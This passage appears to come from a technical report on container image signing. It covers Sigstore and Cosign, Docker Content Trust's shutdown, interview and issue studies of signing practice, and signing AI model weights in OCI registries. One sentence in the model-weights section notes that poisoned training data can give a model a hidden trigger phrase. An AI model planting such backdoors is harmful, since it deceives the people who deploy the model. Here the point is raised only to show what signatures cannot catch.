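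An attacker who takes over a permitted account also meets all four conditions, and the cluster may start the image before anyone reads the log. The proposed remedy is a cooling-off period, which means the cluster accepts an image only after its log entry has existed for a set time.

Suppose the attacker signs malware at noon. Fotiou and colleagues report that entries typically appeared in Sigstore's log after about 12 minutes, so this one appears at 12:12. If the company checks the log once an hour, it finds the entry by 13:12 at the latest. With a waiting period of two hours, the image can't run before 14:12, which leaves at least an hour to block its digest or remove the account from *A*. With a waiting period of 30 minutes, the malware could start at 12:42, as much as half an hour before the company finds the entry.

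In general, the wait *W* has to satisfy

*W* > *M* + *R*,

where *M* is the time between two checks of the log and *R* is the time people need to respond. A company that checks every five minutes but has nobody on duty at night still needs a wait of many hours.

The same wait delays urgent repairs. If the payroll team fixes a security hole that criminals are already exploiting, the old version stays in use for another two hours. An emergency exception would help, but a thief would try to use it too, so it should at least require a second person's approval. Waiting makes most sense for routine updates to systems that hold valuable data.

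Fotiou and colleagues also distinguish between a log's signed promise to add an entry and proof that the entry is there. A log may at first return only the promise. They suggest that a cluster could then download the image but start it only once the log provides the proof. This adds little delay, because the image downloads while the cluster waits for the log.

The system is a working prototype connected to GitHub's and GitLab's build services. Its security evaluation consists of arguments about three kinds of attack and does not measure how quickly a real team would notice and respond. The prototype's Kyverno rule checks the signer and the log proof, but the waiting period is only a proposal.

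### Checks on the machine itself

An admission controller checks only what passes through the API server. Kubernetes can start its own central components from files on a machine, before any admission controller is running. This is probably why Kubernetes recommends policy-controller only for its other images. Anyone with administrator access to a machine can also start a container directly. The controller may also have let an image through because its namespace was exempt, or because the controller was down and its failure policy was Ignore.

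A check in the container runtime, the program that downloads images and starts containers on each machine, can catch all of these. CRI-O, the runtime in Red Hat's OpenShift, and Red Hat's command-line tools Podman and Skopeo all read a file called policy.json. The file has a default rule and rules for particular registries or repositories, and the most specific match applies. A rule can reject every image, accept every image, or require a signature in Red Hat's older format or in Sigstore's.

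The strictest policy rejects every image by default and lists the exceptions. Many systems come with a default that accepts everything, so a machine can have the file and still check nothing. The file can also require the name inside the signature to match the name the user requested. For ordinary Cosign signatures, administrators have to require a match on the repository name only, because the signature doesn't include the tag.

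Containerd, the other widely used runtime, has no such policy language. Since version 2.0, administrators can put verification programs in a certain directory. Containerd runs them before it downloads an image and continues only if every program approves. If the directory is missing or empty, containerd downloads the image without warning, even if the machine was set up incorrectly.

An intruder with full control of the machine can bypass its checks by editing the file or removing the programs. A check that runs only at download also misses images already stored on the machine. The refusal also comes late, because Kubernetes has already accepted the pod and the developer finds out only when it doesn't start. Machine checks therefore work better as a second barrier behind admission than as a replacement for it.

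From version 4.21, OpenShift requires Sigstore signatures on its own component images. This could cause trouble for customers without an internet connection, who copy those images to their own registry and may not have copied the signatures.

In Red Hat's *Admin-ack for Sigstore signature requirements for 4.20-4.21 updates*, an engineer asked for a safeguard in version 4.20. Before upgrading a cluster that uses image mirrors, the administrator would have to confirm that the mirror can store Sigstore signatures and that they copied the cluster's new images with version 4.21 or later of Red Hat's mirroring tool, which includes the signatures automatically. Without this check, an administrator could discover halfway through the upgrade that the cluster was refusing those images.

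## The shutdown of Docker Content Trust and the use of its successors, 2025 to 2026

Docker Content Trust is shutting down in stages. Microsoft began retiring it in Azure's registry in March 2025, Docker followed that summer, and Docker plans to switch off the Notary service behind Docker Hub on 8 December 2026. Most people won't notice, since fewer than 0.05% of Docker Hub downloads used the feature. Those who did use it will lose its signature check when the service shuts down, whether or not the publishers of their images have started signing with another tool.

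### The timetable

The dates in the table come from Microsoft and from notices that Docker published in 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Microsoft deprecates Content Trust in Azure Container Registry | It still works, but customers should move to Notation |
| 29 July 2025 | Docker announces the retirement | Docker's official images go first |
| 8 August 2025 | The oldest certificates for official images begin to expire | Downloads of these images start to fail for users who check signatures |
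| 14 and 15 July 2026 | Trial outages of four hours each | Publishers can't sign |
| 10 and 12 August 2026 | Trial outages of four hours each | Users can't check signatures |
| 8 December 2026 | Docker shuts down notary.docker.io | Signing and checking end on Docker Hub |
| 31 March 2028 | Microsoft removes Content Trust from Azure's registry | Signing and checking end there too |

Microsoft gave its customers three years to move off Docker Content Trust. Docker gave publishers a little over 16 months, but people who checked signatures on official images had only ten days between the announcement and the first expiry date.

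Docker scheduled the trial outages to expose forgotten settings. An administrator may have turned on Content Trust years ago in a shell profile, a Dockerfile or a build server's configuration, and a brief failure in July or August was a chance to find the setting before December. However, each of the four trials began at 8 a.m. Pacific time and lasted only about four hours, so a nightly 2 a.m. build in Berlin would have missed them all.

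### Why the users who checked were the ones whose downloads failed

The certificates for official images began to expire ten years after Docker released Content Trust, which fits the ten-year default lifetime of Notary's root files.

Docker called replacing the expiring certificates "impractical" and let them lapse. Its client saved a repository's certificate on the first download and, according to Docker, never refreshed the saved copy. If Docker had put a new certificate on its server, a client with the old copy would have kept using the expired one. Website owners can routinely replace expiring certificates because browsers fetch the certificate again on every visit.

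TUF has a procedure for replacing a root key, so the fault seems to be in Docker's client. But Docker's notice doesn't explain why the client kept its old copy.

Suppose two build servers download Docker's official Python image every night, and in 2019 an administrator set DOCKER_CONTENT_TRUST=1 on only the first. When the certificate expires, the first server rejects the image and its builds stop. The second server doesn't check the certificate, so its builds continue. Docker's workaround was to unset the variable on the first server, after which neither server verifies the image's signature.

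The client was right to refuse images with expired certificates, because if it had accepted them, an attacker could have used an expired certificate too. But builds broke only for users who had turned on signature verification, and the official remedy was to turn it off.

The final shutdown will probably have the same effect on every remaining user. A client with Content Trust enabled will refuse every tag once Notary stops responding, though downloads by digest should still work.

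### What Docker offers instead

Docker lists several options for the people affected. The first and quickest is to unset the `DOCKER_CONTENT_TRUST` variable, which makes downloads work again but removes the signature check. Users can also request images by digest. To establish who published an image, Docker recommends that publishers sign with Cosign or Notation and that companies enforce the signatures with an admission controller.

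Docker can't convert the old signatures or make new ones for publishers. Users of other people's images have to ask each publisher if it plans to sign with a newer tool. Some publishers will have abandoned their images and won't answer. A user who depends on such an image could look up its signed digest before 8 December and request the image by that digest from then on. After the shutdown, users can no longer look up signed digests in Docker's Notary service.

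Microsoft recommends only Notation, with keys stored in its own key vault and signatures checked in build pipelines or Kubernetes clusters. A company that uses images from many publishers may therefore encounter both Cosign and Notation signatures and have to maintain trust settings for each.

Content Trust was awkward for publishers, but users could turn on signature checking for every ordinary `docker pull` by setting one environment variable. Docker's guide offers no such setting for Cosign or Notation signatures. Users have to run a separate program first, then pull the image by the digest that the program checked.

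Docker suggests that people who used Content Trust to check base images switch to Docker Hardened Images, a free catalog of small images that Docker rebuilds when new vulnerabilities appear. Each image comes with a signature, a list of its software components, and a signed record of how Docker built it. A signature protects only those who verify it, so Docker goes too far in saying that the integrity checks users relied on before are therefore "guaranteed". Changing a base image can also take more work than changing a verification tool, since a program may need something that the smaller image leaves out.

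### The OpenPubkey plan and today's official images

Docker had a different successor in mind in 2023, when it planned to sign its official images with OpenPubkey. This is a way of signing with a login identity that needs no certificate authority such as Sigstore's Fulcio. The signing program generates a key pair and computes

*n* = H(*pk*, *r*),

where *pk* is the public key, *r* is a random number and H is a hash function. It sends *n* along with the login request. The login provider, for example Google, copies *n* into the token it signs. Anyone who later receives the token, *pk* and *r* can recompute *n* and see that this key belongs to that account. Google has in effect certified the key without knowing it.

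A participant in a study of Sigstore users said one reason to consider OpenPubkey was that it left attackers one fewer service to break into. But OpenPubkey also doesn't include a public log, so a publisher who wants a record of every signature has to add one.

Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, list Docker among OpenPubkey's users. They date OpenPubkey's launch as a Linux Foundation project to October 2023 and note that the company BastionZero was already using the underlying program by early 2021. BastionZero joined Cloudflare in May 2024.

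Neither of Docker's retirement notices mentions OpenPubkey. In July 2025, Docker promised a new signing method for official images "in the near future", based on "modern, widely-used tools". That description fits Cosign better than OpenPubkey. When Kalu and colleagues compared the projects, Cosign had about 5,600 GitHub stars, a rough measure of interest, and OpenPubkey had 881. In the 2026 notice, Docker names Cosign and Notation as the two projects that have replaced Content Trust's signing functions on Docker Hub.

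Docker thus appears to have moved away from OpenPubkey, but neither notice says so. The 2026 notice also doesn't explain how Docker now signs official images. It directs people who verified base images to the hardened catalog and doesn't describe new signatures on the images they already use. It confirms that hardened images are signed but doesn't name the signing tool.

### Counting signatures

Sigstore's public log makes signatures easy to count. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites 46 million signatures in the 13 months after Sigstore's public release in 2021. By comparison, in the large study of Docker Hub, 2.5% of 9.52 million tags were signed, or about 238,000 over more than eight years.

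The gap is so wide that signing with Sigstore is almost certainly more common than signing with Content Trust ever was. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Sigstore's total includes every kind of file, such as software packages and documents, while the Docker Hub figure covers only repositories with at least five tags. Automated builds also inflate Sigstore's total. A project that builds and signs 100 images a night adds 36,500 signatures a year, even if nobody ever downloads most of those images. To find the share of images that are signed, researchers would have to repeat the Docker Hub study and look for Cosign and Notation signatures in the registry.

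Automation can also fail without anyone noticing. *Docker Hub Immutable Tags* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a release in which the build uploaded an image under its version tags and then tried to add a tag for the exact version of the source code. Docker Hub refused this last tag under a rule that makes tags permanent for safety. The run stopped before the signing step, and the image stayed available without a signature. Users who required a signature would have noticed the first time they downloaded the image.

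### Why checks are harder to count

Verification leaves much less evidence than signing. Content Trust clients contacted Docker's Notary server for every check, so Docker could measure use. Cosign and Notation check signatures on the user's own machine. The registry's logs can show that somebody fetched a signature but not whether they verified it, because a program that copies images to another registry sends similar requests. Requests to Sigstore don't measure verification either, because a user with a bundle and saved keys can verify a signature without contacting it.

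Even an accurate count of verifications would need careful interpretation, because one company's admission controller could add thousands a day by checking the same image each time Kubernetes replaces a pod.

The best evidence on signature checking therefore comes from interviews with security practitioners. Both *Why Johnny* and an earlier paper from the same research group, *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024), use such interviews. The earlier paper compares where 18 practitioners at 13 organizations sign software and where they check signatures.

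| Practice | Participants out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Their team signs its finished products | 18 |
| Their team signs what its build system produces | 14 |
| They check signatures on source code before building | 4 |
| They check signatures on software from third parties | 3 |
| They check the build system's signatures before deployment | 2, from one organization |

One participant's company signed hundreds of container images a day, a process that had taken considerable engineering work to set up. The participant said that, as far as they knew, none of the company's customers verified the signatures.

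Most participants said they didn't check signatures because open-source components rarely have them, and because knowing who signed a component doesn't make that person trustworthy. They relied instead on methods such as scanning for vulnerabilities, rebuilding the software from source or keeping approved copies on their own servers. Some of this is sensible, since a scan can find a flaw that the publisher didn't know about when signing. But a scanner may miss a well-hidden change to an image, which a signature check would catch if the attacker didn't have the publisher's key.

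Eighteen people are too few for meaningful percentages, and the researchers recruited many of them through conference organizers and projects concerned with software supply chains, so they probably care more about signatures than most people do. If only three of them check signatures on other people's software, the practice is probably even rarer at ordinary companies. The remark about customers is weaker evidence, because a vendor can't easily see what its customers do.

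### What Sigstore users said about verification

*Why Johnny* evidently draws on the same interviews as the paper that reported those results, so it does not independently confirm them. Both papers describe 18 interviews and 506 coded notes, and their lists of participants are almost identical. *Why Johnny* uses 17 of the interviews and focuses on Sigstore.

Thirteen of the 17 participants said their organizations used Sigstore. Two had moved to it from Notary, partly because Notary was updated infrequently and worked poorly with other software. One participant's organization still used Notary v1. Eight participants praised Sigstore's ease of use, and one of them described the whole process as one command to sign and another to verify.

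That description suits a public project on GitHub better than a company with private networks. Another participant's company had not adopted the Rekor log because it had to validate everything on networks without an internet connection, and saw little value in a log entry it couldn't check there. Cosign's newer bundles, which include the log's proof, should remove much of this objection. Other participants worried that the public log would expose information about their company's software. Three of the eight participants who used Rekor were still trying it out.

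The participants said almost nothing about monitoring the log. Kalu and colleagues suggest that practitioners either don't do this yet or don't realize how much the system depends on it.

The researchers tried to test their findings with a wider survey. After five months of requests in the Sigstore community, they had 13 responses, of which seven were complete enough to use.

### 3,900 complaints and requests

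For the 2026 study, Kalu and colleagues used a larger source, GitHub issues, which are public posts where users report problems with a program or ask for changes. They collected about 3,900 issues from November 2021 to November 2025, covering five projects: Sigstore, Notation, OpenPubkey, Keyfactor's signing software and HashiCorp Vault, which stores passwords and keys.

Two analysts read 180 issues, using 100 to develop classification rules and the other 80 to test whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could apply them. They then had the model classify the rest. In total, 2,965 issues, or 76%, concerned usability.

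The three-quarters figure is a share of issues, not users. The researchers counted any obstacle that kept people from completing a task, including a missing feature, so these issues didn't necessarily describe something confusing. Half of the 2,965 issues included a request for a new or better feature. An issue could belong to several categories, so some of these also described confusion or a bug.

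Nearly half of the issues came from Vault, and many of those had little to do with container images. Leaving out Vault hardly changes the overall percentage, since 78% of the remaining issues also concerned usability. The programs differ more in which parts caused trouble, as the table shows. Its percentages are shares of all the labels the researchers assigned for the affected part of a program.

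| Affected part | All five projects | Cosign | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tools | 19.4% | 30.3% | 36.2% |
| Signing | 7.1% | 17.5% | 15.6% |
| Verification | 6.8% | 17.5% | 12.4% |

Policy and configuration came second overall, with 14.8%. Kalu and colleagues also describe verification as one of the most prominent sources of trouble. It ranked only seventh across the five projects, but their description fits Cosign and Notation much better. The labels for the affected part are less certain than the 76% figure. The model agreed with the analysts on almost every decision about whether an issue concerned usability, but on only 67% to 76% of these labels, depending on the test.

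In one Notation issue report, verification failed with a general error, and the user had to turn on debugging output to learn that the certificate's identity didn't match the policy. Other Notation users asked for templates to avoid editing the policy file by hand. A Cosign user found verification instructions that left out the signer's identity and the login provider, both of which Cosign required. Someone who follows such instructions gets an error on a correctly signed image and can't easily tell it from an error caused by an attack.

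Kalu and colleagues recommend that tools show which condition failed and what to do next, and let users test a policy before it takes effect. Both changes would help administrators who are about to start refusing unsigned images, because a mistake in the policy can stop a deployment.

### What the issue counts cannot show

The number of complaints about a task depends on how many people attempt it. Suppose 1,000 people sign images with a tool and 100 verify them, and each group reports 20 problems on GitHub. The verifiers report problems at ten times the signers' rate (20% against 2%), even though the two totals are equal. If verification is as rare as the interviews suggest, its share of the issues may understate how hard it is.

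The same difficulty affects changes over time. The researchers fitted the model

log E[*Y*ₜ] = β₀ + β₁*t*,

where *Y*ₜ is the number of usability issues in month *t*. The expected number changes by a factor of *e* to the power β₁ each month. For Cosign, β₁ was −0.0382, a fall of 3.75% a month, so the expected number at the end of the four years was about a sixth of the number at the start. Notation's fell by 3.17% a month, to about a fifth. OpenPubkey's rose by 4.12% a month.

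Cosign may have become easier to use, its users may have learned to work around its problems, or the most active users may have reported their complaints in the first year and then stopped. Rising numbers for OpenPubkey could mean that it was getting worse or that more people were trying it. Kalu and colleagues therefore warn against treating a decline as proof of better usability.

GitHub issues also leave out people who never installed the tool, gave up without reporting a problem, or got help from their company's support staff. Someone who turns verification off because it keeps failing may never report it. So the study is a good guide to what the developers should fix, but it can't establish how many people verify images or why others don't.

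### One signed answer per image

The Kubernetes project has direct experience of users who don't check. Its signatures confirm only that an image went through the project's official publishing process. Users who want to know how the image was built, and from which source code, need its provenance. This is a kind of attestation that follows SLSA, a framework for protecting software builds from tampering. In *One Signed Answer*, published on 28 October 2026, the project acknowledges that "in practice few people do it".

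The reason it gives is how much a user has to know. To check an image's provenance, they need to know who builds the image, which identity signs the provenance, which build system the provenance should name, and which source repository the code should come from. A company that runs images from 20 projects could need 80 such facts, and would have to update them whenever a project changed its build system.

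Kubernetes now does this work when it publishes an image. According to Kubernetes, the process has three parts:

1. The release process builds the image and attaches signed provenance to it.
2. The image promoter, the program that copies finished images to registry.k8s.io, checks the provenance.
3. The promoter signs a short summary of the result and attaches it to the image. The summary names the program that made the check, whether the image passed and which SLSA level it reached.

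A user then needs only one rule for all these images. Cosign checks that the promoter's account signed the summary, and a second command checks that the result is "PASSED" and the level is high enough. Cosign 3 finds the summaries by default, but Cosign 2 users have to add an option.

The summaries for Kubernetes' own releases begin with version 1.38.0-beta.0 and also cover later updates to older versions. An administrator who required a summary for every image today would block older releases without one.

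These summaries attest that an image meets at least SLSA build level 1, which requires provenance to exist but offers little protection against forgery. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs the provenance, and level 3 adds stronger separation between builds. Users can ask for a higher level if the image has reached it.

The summary also moves trust to the promoter. Someone who took over the promoter's signing account could approve a malicious image, and a user who read only the summary wouldn't notice. The original provenance remains attached, so careful users can still check it. For other users, the benefit outweighs this risk, because they weren't checking the provenance anyway. Google Cloud publishes the same kind of summary for the machine images in its Kubernetes service.

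Linux distributions have long given their users a single answer of this kind. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that Debian and Fedora build packages on their own systems and sign the result, so a package that the installer accepts is one the distribution built. The installer makes that check itself, whereas a Kubernetes cluster will run an image with no summary unless its administrator has written a rule to refuse it.

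## Signing model weights distributed through container registries

A registry can store any files listed in a manifest, and companies now also use registries for AI models. A large language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training. A separate program, the model server, loads the weights and answers requests. *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* (Qi, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) calls the distribution of large weight files a bottleneck that organizations often overlook until it becomes serious.

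The OCI uses the general term "artifact" for content such as model weights stored in a registry. Docker chose the OCI artifact format for models because developers already know it and existing registries accept it. Cosign and Notation can sign model artifacts without modification to either tool. But weights are often converted out of the registry's format before a server loads them, and the signature then no longer covers the files in use.

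### How far models have moved into registries

Docker Model Runner can download and run models from Docker Hub, any other OCI registry or Hugging Face. In June 2025 Docker announced commands for packaging and uploading models, and in October it added IBM's Granite 4.0 models to Docker Hub's catalog.

Docker has its own model format, while ModelPack, a project with maintainers and contributors from Nutanix, Ant, Jozu and Red Hat, publishes an open specification that any company can use. CNCF's *Advancing AI Model Interoperability with Docker and ModelPack* (2026) explains that registries accept both formats, but that using Docker's can limit where a model runs. Docker Model Runner can now produce ModelPack artifacts with the `--format=cncf` flag. According to VMware, the KitOps tool bundles a model with its datasets, code and documentation.

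KServe, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes, can use a ModelCar, an ordinary container image with the model files inside. Red Hat's *Packaging your AI model into an OCI image* recommends ModelCars for offline environments and says they are the only approach Red Hat tests and supports there.

Kubernetes can attach an artifact to a pod as a read-only folder, called an image volume. The feature first appeared in version 1.31 and became stable in 1.36. Its design document, *KEP-4639* (2024), lists model weights as one of the intended uses.

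Support is therefore broad, but there are few figures on use. In March 2026, ModelPack's specification had 182 stars on GitHub and its command-line tool had 63, compared with about 5,600 for Cosign. Stars are a poor measure of use here, since someone can use the format through Docker's tool without visiting the project's page.

### One short manifest and 140 GB of weights

Suppose a publisher releases a model called chat-70b, with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) stored in two bytes each:

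70 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 140 × 10⁹ bytes = 140 GB.

Publishers usually split weights of this size into several files, or shards. Slides on *ModelPack* show a packaging tool turning each shard into one layer and adding small layers for files such as the settings of the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces the model can process. If chat-70b has 28 shards of 5 GB and four small files, its manifest lists 32 layers and, at roughly 250 bytes per entry, is about 8 kilobytes long.

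Cosign and Notation sign the digest of this manifest without opening the layers, so signing works the same way whether a layer contains a web server or a shard of model weights. SUSE's *Signature verifier policies* notes that a Sigstore signature can be for a container image or a more generic artifact.

A client can verify the signature on chat-70b after fetching only a few kilobytes, but it still has to download and hash all 32 layers. A processor core that hashes 1 GB a second takes 140 seconds to do this, while the download takes at least 112 seconds over a 10-gigabit connection. Each shard has its own digest, so two cores can hash different shards as they arrive and keep up with the download. If one shard is damaged, the client has to fetch only that 5 GB shard again.

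An admission controller can check the signature on chat-70b about as quickly as the signature on a small image, because it needs only the 8-kilobyte manifest. The machine that downloads the 140 gigabytes of weights has to hash them and compare the results with the digests in the manifest. A client that verifies the signature but skips this step has not checked the weights.

Even when all 140 GB match the signed digest, the signature only identifies the publisher and doesn't show how the model behaves. An attacker might have slipped manipulated examples into the training data so that the model behaves normally until a request contains a certain phrase. If the publisher doesn't know this and signs the weights, every check still succeeds.

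Some model formats also carry a more ordinary danger because their files can contain program code as well as numbers. Ayushi and Sharma (2026), two engineers at Red Hat, warn in *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* that a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) can run arbitrary code when a program loads it. A scanner can look for such code whether or not the model is signed. Hidden behavior in the weights is much harder to find, and signing doesn't help find it.

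### After the weights leave the registry

A company with 20 model servers may unpack chat-70b once onto a shared disk, for example with KitOps's unpack command, instead of downloading it 20 times. The signature in the registry stays valid, but anyone who can write to the disk can replace a shard, and the servers will load the new one. Checking the files against the manifest again may not be simple. If the layers are archives, the manifest contains the hash of each archive, not the hash of the file inside.

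Many users also change the weights on purpose. Quantization stores each number less precisely so the model fits in less memory. At four bits per parameter, chat-70b shrinks from 140 GB to about 35 GB. This changes the shards' digests, so the publisher's signature doesn't cover the new shards. The same happens when someone merges an adapter, a small set of changes from additional training, into the weights. Ayushi and Sharma list both cases among what "still break[s]" in model verification.

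A publisher can solve part of this problem by releasing and signing the most popular quantized versions. The Kubernetes project likewise suggests a separate artifact for each level of quantization when using its image volumes. A company that converts a model itself can sign the result and attach an attestation containing the original's digest. Its users must then trust the company's conversion as well as the original publisher.

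Packaging the same weights in a second format produces a new manifest, so a publisher who offers a model such as chat-70b in both Docker's format and ModelPack's has to sign both manifests.

Other model servers download their weights only after they start. By then the admission controller has approved the server's image, and the download doesn't pass through the Kubernetes API server. NVIDIA's NIM, a family of ready-made model servers, works this way. A file inside each NIM image lists which version of the model to download from NVIDIA's catalog.

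According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, NIM automatically checks the downloaded files against expected checksums. If an attacker controls the download server, this check stops them only if the expected checksums come from somewhere else, such as a signed container image.

### Image volumes and the rules for images

An image volume avoids several of these problems. The weights stay in the machine's image storage, the container can't write to them, and Kubernetes fetches them before the server starts. But the model's name appears in an unusual place in the request. This pod adapts the example in Kubernetes' design document to chat-70b:

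```
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: chatbot
spec:
  volumes:
  - name: weights
    image:                     # the model, from a registry
      reference: registry.example.com/chat-70b:1.0
      pullPolicy: IfNotPresent
  containers:
  - name: server               # the program that loads it
    image: registry.example.com/model-server:3.2
    volumeMounts:
    - name: weights
      mountPath: /models
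```

The Kyverno policy in the section on admission requires a signature for every entry in `images.containers`. In this pod, that list contains model-server:3.2 but not chat-70b:1.0. An unsigned model would therefore pass, even though it comes from a registry that the policy covers. In 2024, the design document warned that existing tools that check a pod's images "will need to be updated" to look at volumes.

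There is little sign that the main tools check image volumes yet. Kyverno's guide to the policy type says that it extracts images from pods automatically, but doesn't mention image volumes. Administrators can write their own expressions to find image names, though the guide describes these only for custom resources and JSON files. Sigstore's policy-controller matches its policies against "the image being deployed" and probably has the same gap. Kubernetes also has a built-in interface for sending a pod's images to an outside checker, but the request has a list of containers and no field for volumes, according to *Image Policy API (v1alpha1)*, updated for version 1.36.

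This evidence comes from documentation, which may not describe everything a tool does. An administrator can check by trying to start a pod that has a signed server and an unsigned model on a test cluster.

Until the tools check volumes, administrators can at least stop tags from moving. Kubernetes can evaluate a short expression for each new pod, such as this one, which accepts image volumes only if they name a digest:

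```
!has(object.spec.volumes) || object.spec.volumes.all(v,
  !has(v.image) || v.image.reference.contains('@sha256:'))
```

The expression doesn't check signatures, so someone has to verify the model's signature before writing its digest into the pod's definition. Without a rule like this, a model can change between restarts. The design document presents that as a convenience because users can update a volume by moving a tag like "latest" and restarting the pod.

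Signature checks on each machine may cover the gap better. Kubernetes downloads image volumes through the same container runtime request that it uses for container images, so the signature rules in CRI-O's policy.json should apply to both. Red Hat's *Manage secure signatures with sigstore* describes how OpenShift copies such rules from one central object to every machine in the cluster. These may be the only signature checks on model volumes. The supported artifact types depend on the runtime, so this setup also needs to be tested with an unsigned model.

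ModelCars are easier to check because KServe runs the ModelCar as an extra container in the server's pod, where existing image policies should apply to it. Harbor's rule against downloading unsigned content would probably help with either method, because the registry enforces it.

### Signing a list of files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a model signing format that doesn't depend on a registry. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way for organizations to verify the models they build, deploy or use. OpenSSF points out that one team usually trains a large model and another puts it into production.

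For a model with files *f*₁ to *f*ₙ at paths *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the signing program builds the list

*L* = [(*p*₁, H(*f*₁)), …, (*p*ₙ, H(*f*ₙ))]

and signs it, σ = Sign(*sk*, *L*). It stores *L* and σ together in a Sigstore bundle, the same kind of file that Cosign 3 uses. Publishers can sign with an ordinary key pair, a certificate or a login identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the software in April 2025, recommends the last of these and wants every training system to sign its models automatically.

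A user verifies a model by running the program on its folder. According to the tool's page on PyPI, the program first checks the signature, then hashes the model's files again and compares the results with the signed list. If somebody has replaced the seventh shard of chat-70b on the shared disk, its hash no longer matches *L* and verification fails.

| Situation | Cosign or Notation signature in a registry | OpenSSF model signature |
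|---|---|---|
| Checking the signer before the download | Needs only the manifest and signature | Needs only the signature file |
| Weights unpacked to a shared disk | Doesn't cover later changes | The user can hash the files again |
| Same files in a new package | Needs a new signature | Stays valid |
| Quantized weights or a merged adapter | Needs a new signature | Needs a new signature |
| An older signed version | Passes if the user accepts that signer | Passes if the user accepts that signer |

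The two methods work well together because a company can check the registry signature when a model arrives and the file signature whenever a server loads it from disk. In January 2026, the developer SequeI (2026) proposed combining them in Red Hat's version of the OpenSSF tool. The change would let users sign a model in the registry without downloading it and later compare local files with the signed copy.

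### Checking the files when a pod starts

Sigstore's model validation operator runs the file check inside Kubernetes. An administrator specifies where the model and its signature are stored and whose signature to accept. When a user creates a pod with a certain label, the operator adds a container that verifies the model. The model server starts only if verification succeeds.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes the operator as an early alpha version. The operator supports only one set of rules per namespace, so two models from different signers may need separate namespaces. It also ignores pods without the label. Ayushi and Sharma combine the operator with Kyverno policies that block pods using unsigned models. These policies would also cover pods without the label if they reliably recognized which pods load a model.

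Hashing every file at each start is slow for large models. At 1 GB a second, each new chat-70b pod waits 140 seconds, and 20 pods starting together read 2.8 terabytes from the shared disk. Unless the disk is read-only, a file could also change after the check but before the server loads it.

Sigstore plans to support models packaged as OCI artifacts, which would let the operator check a signed manifest without downloading the whole model. It also wants to add model checks to policy-controller. Both changes would shorten the wait, but someone would still have to hash the weights on the machine that uses them.

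### NVIDIA's signed models

NVIDIA is the largest documented user of the OpenSSF format. In *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company says that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog. Signed models have a badge on the website. One of them, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, is listed at 131.43 GB. NVIDIA has since also adopted the format for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents.

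The badge confirms only that NVIDIA signed the model. To check a model for a NIM server, a user has to find the right version in the container, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run the verification program.

This procedure has two weaknesses. Users following NVIDIA's instructions download the certificate from the same NGC service as the model, so a new user has to trust that service, much as with trust on first use. They also download the model into a new folder and verify it there, but the NIM server normally downloads its own copy. The check therefore covers the running model only if the user makes the server load the verified files.

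### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA's catalog shows that a large publisher can sign all its models, but users download these models with NVIDIA's own tool rather than through the OCI interface. HiddenLayer says that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, is also adopting the OpenSSF format, but Kaggle isn't a container registry either.

Red Hat is the clearest example of a publisher that signs models in an OCI registry. It tells customers how to verify a Granite model at registry.redhat.io with an ordinary `cosign verify` command. Customers get the public key from Red Hat's customer portal, which is safer than getting it from the registry.

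No study has counted signed models across OCI registries the way Schorlemmer and colleagues counted signed tags on Docker Hub. Ayushi and Sharma, two engineers who work on this kind of infrastructure, say that publishers "almost never" sign AI models. This is their impression rather than a measurement, but the few published examples are consistent with it.

No widely used client appears to require a publisher's signature on a model by default. NIM automatically verifies only checksums, Red Hat's customers have to run Cosign themselves, and Sigstore's operator checks only labelled pods. Red Hat's *Implement Model Signing and Security Process* calls for signatures on the models the company packages as artifacts or ModelCars, but leaves run-time checks out of scope. In early 2026, a separate request to add model signature checks to Red Hat's cluster security product was still an unresolved placeholder.
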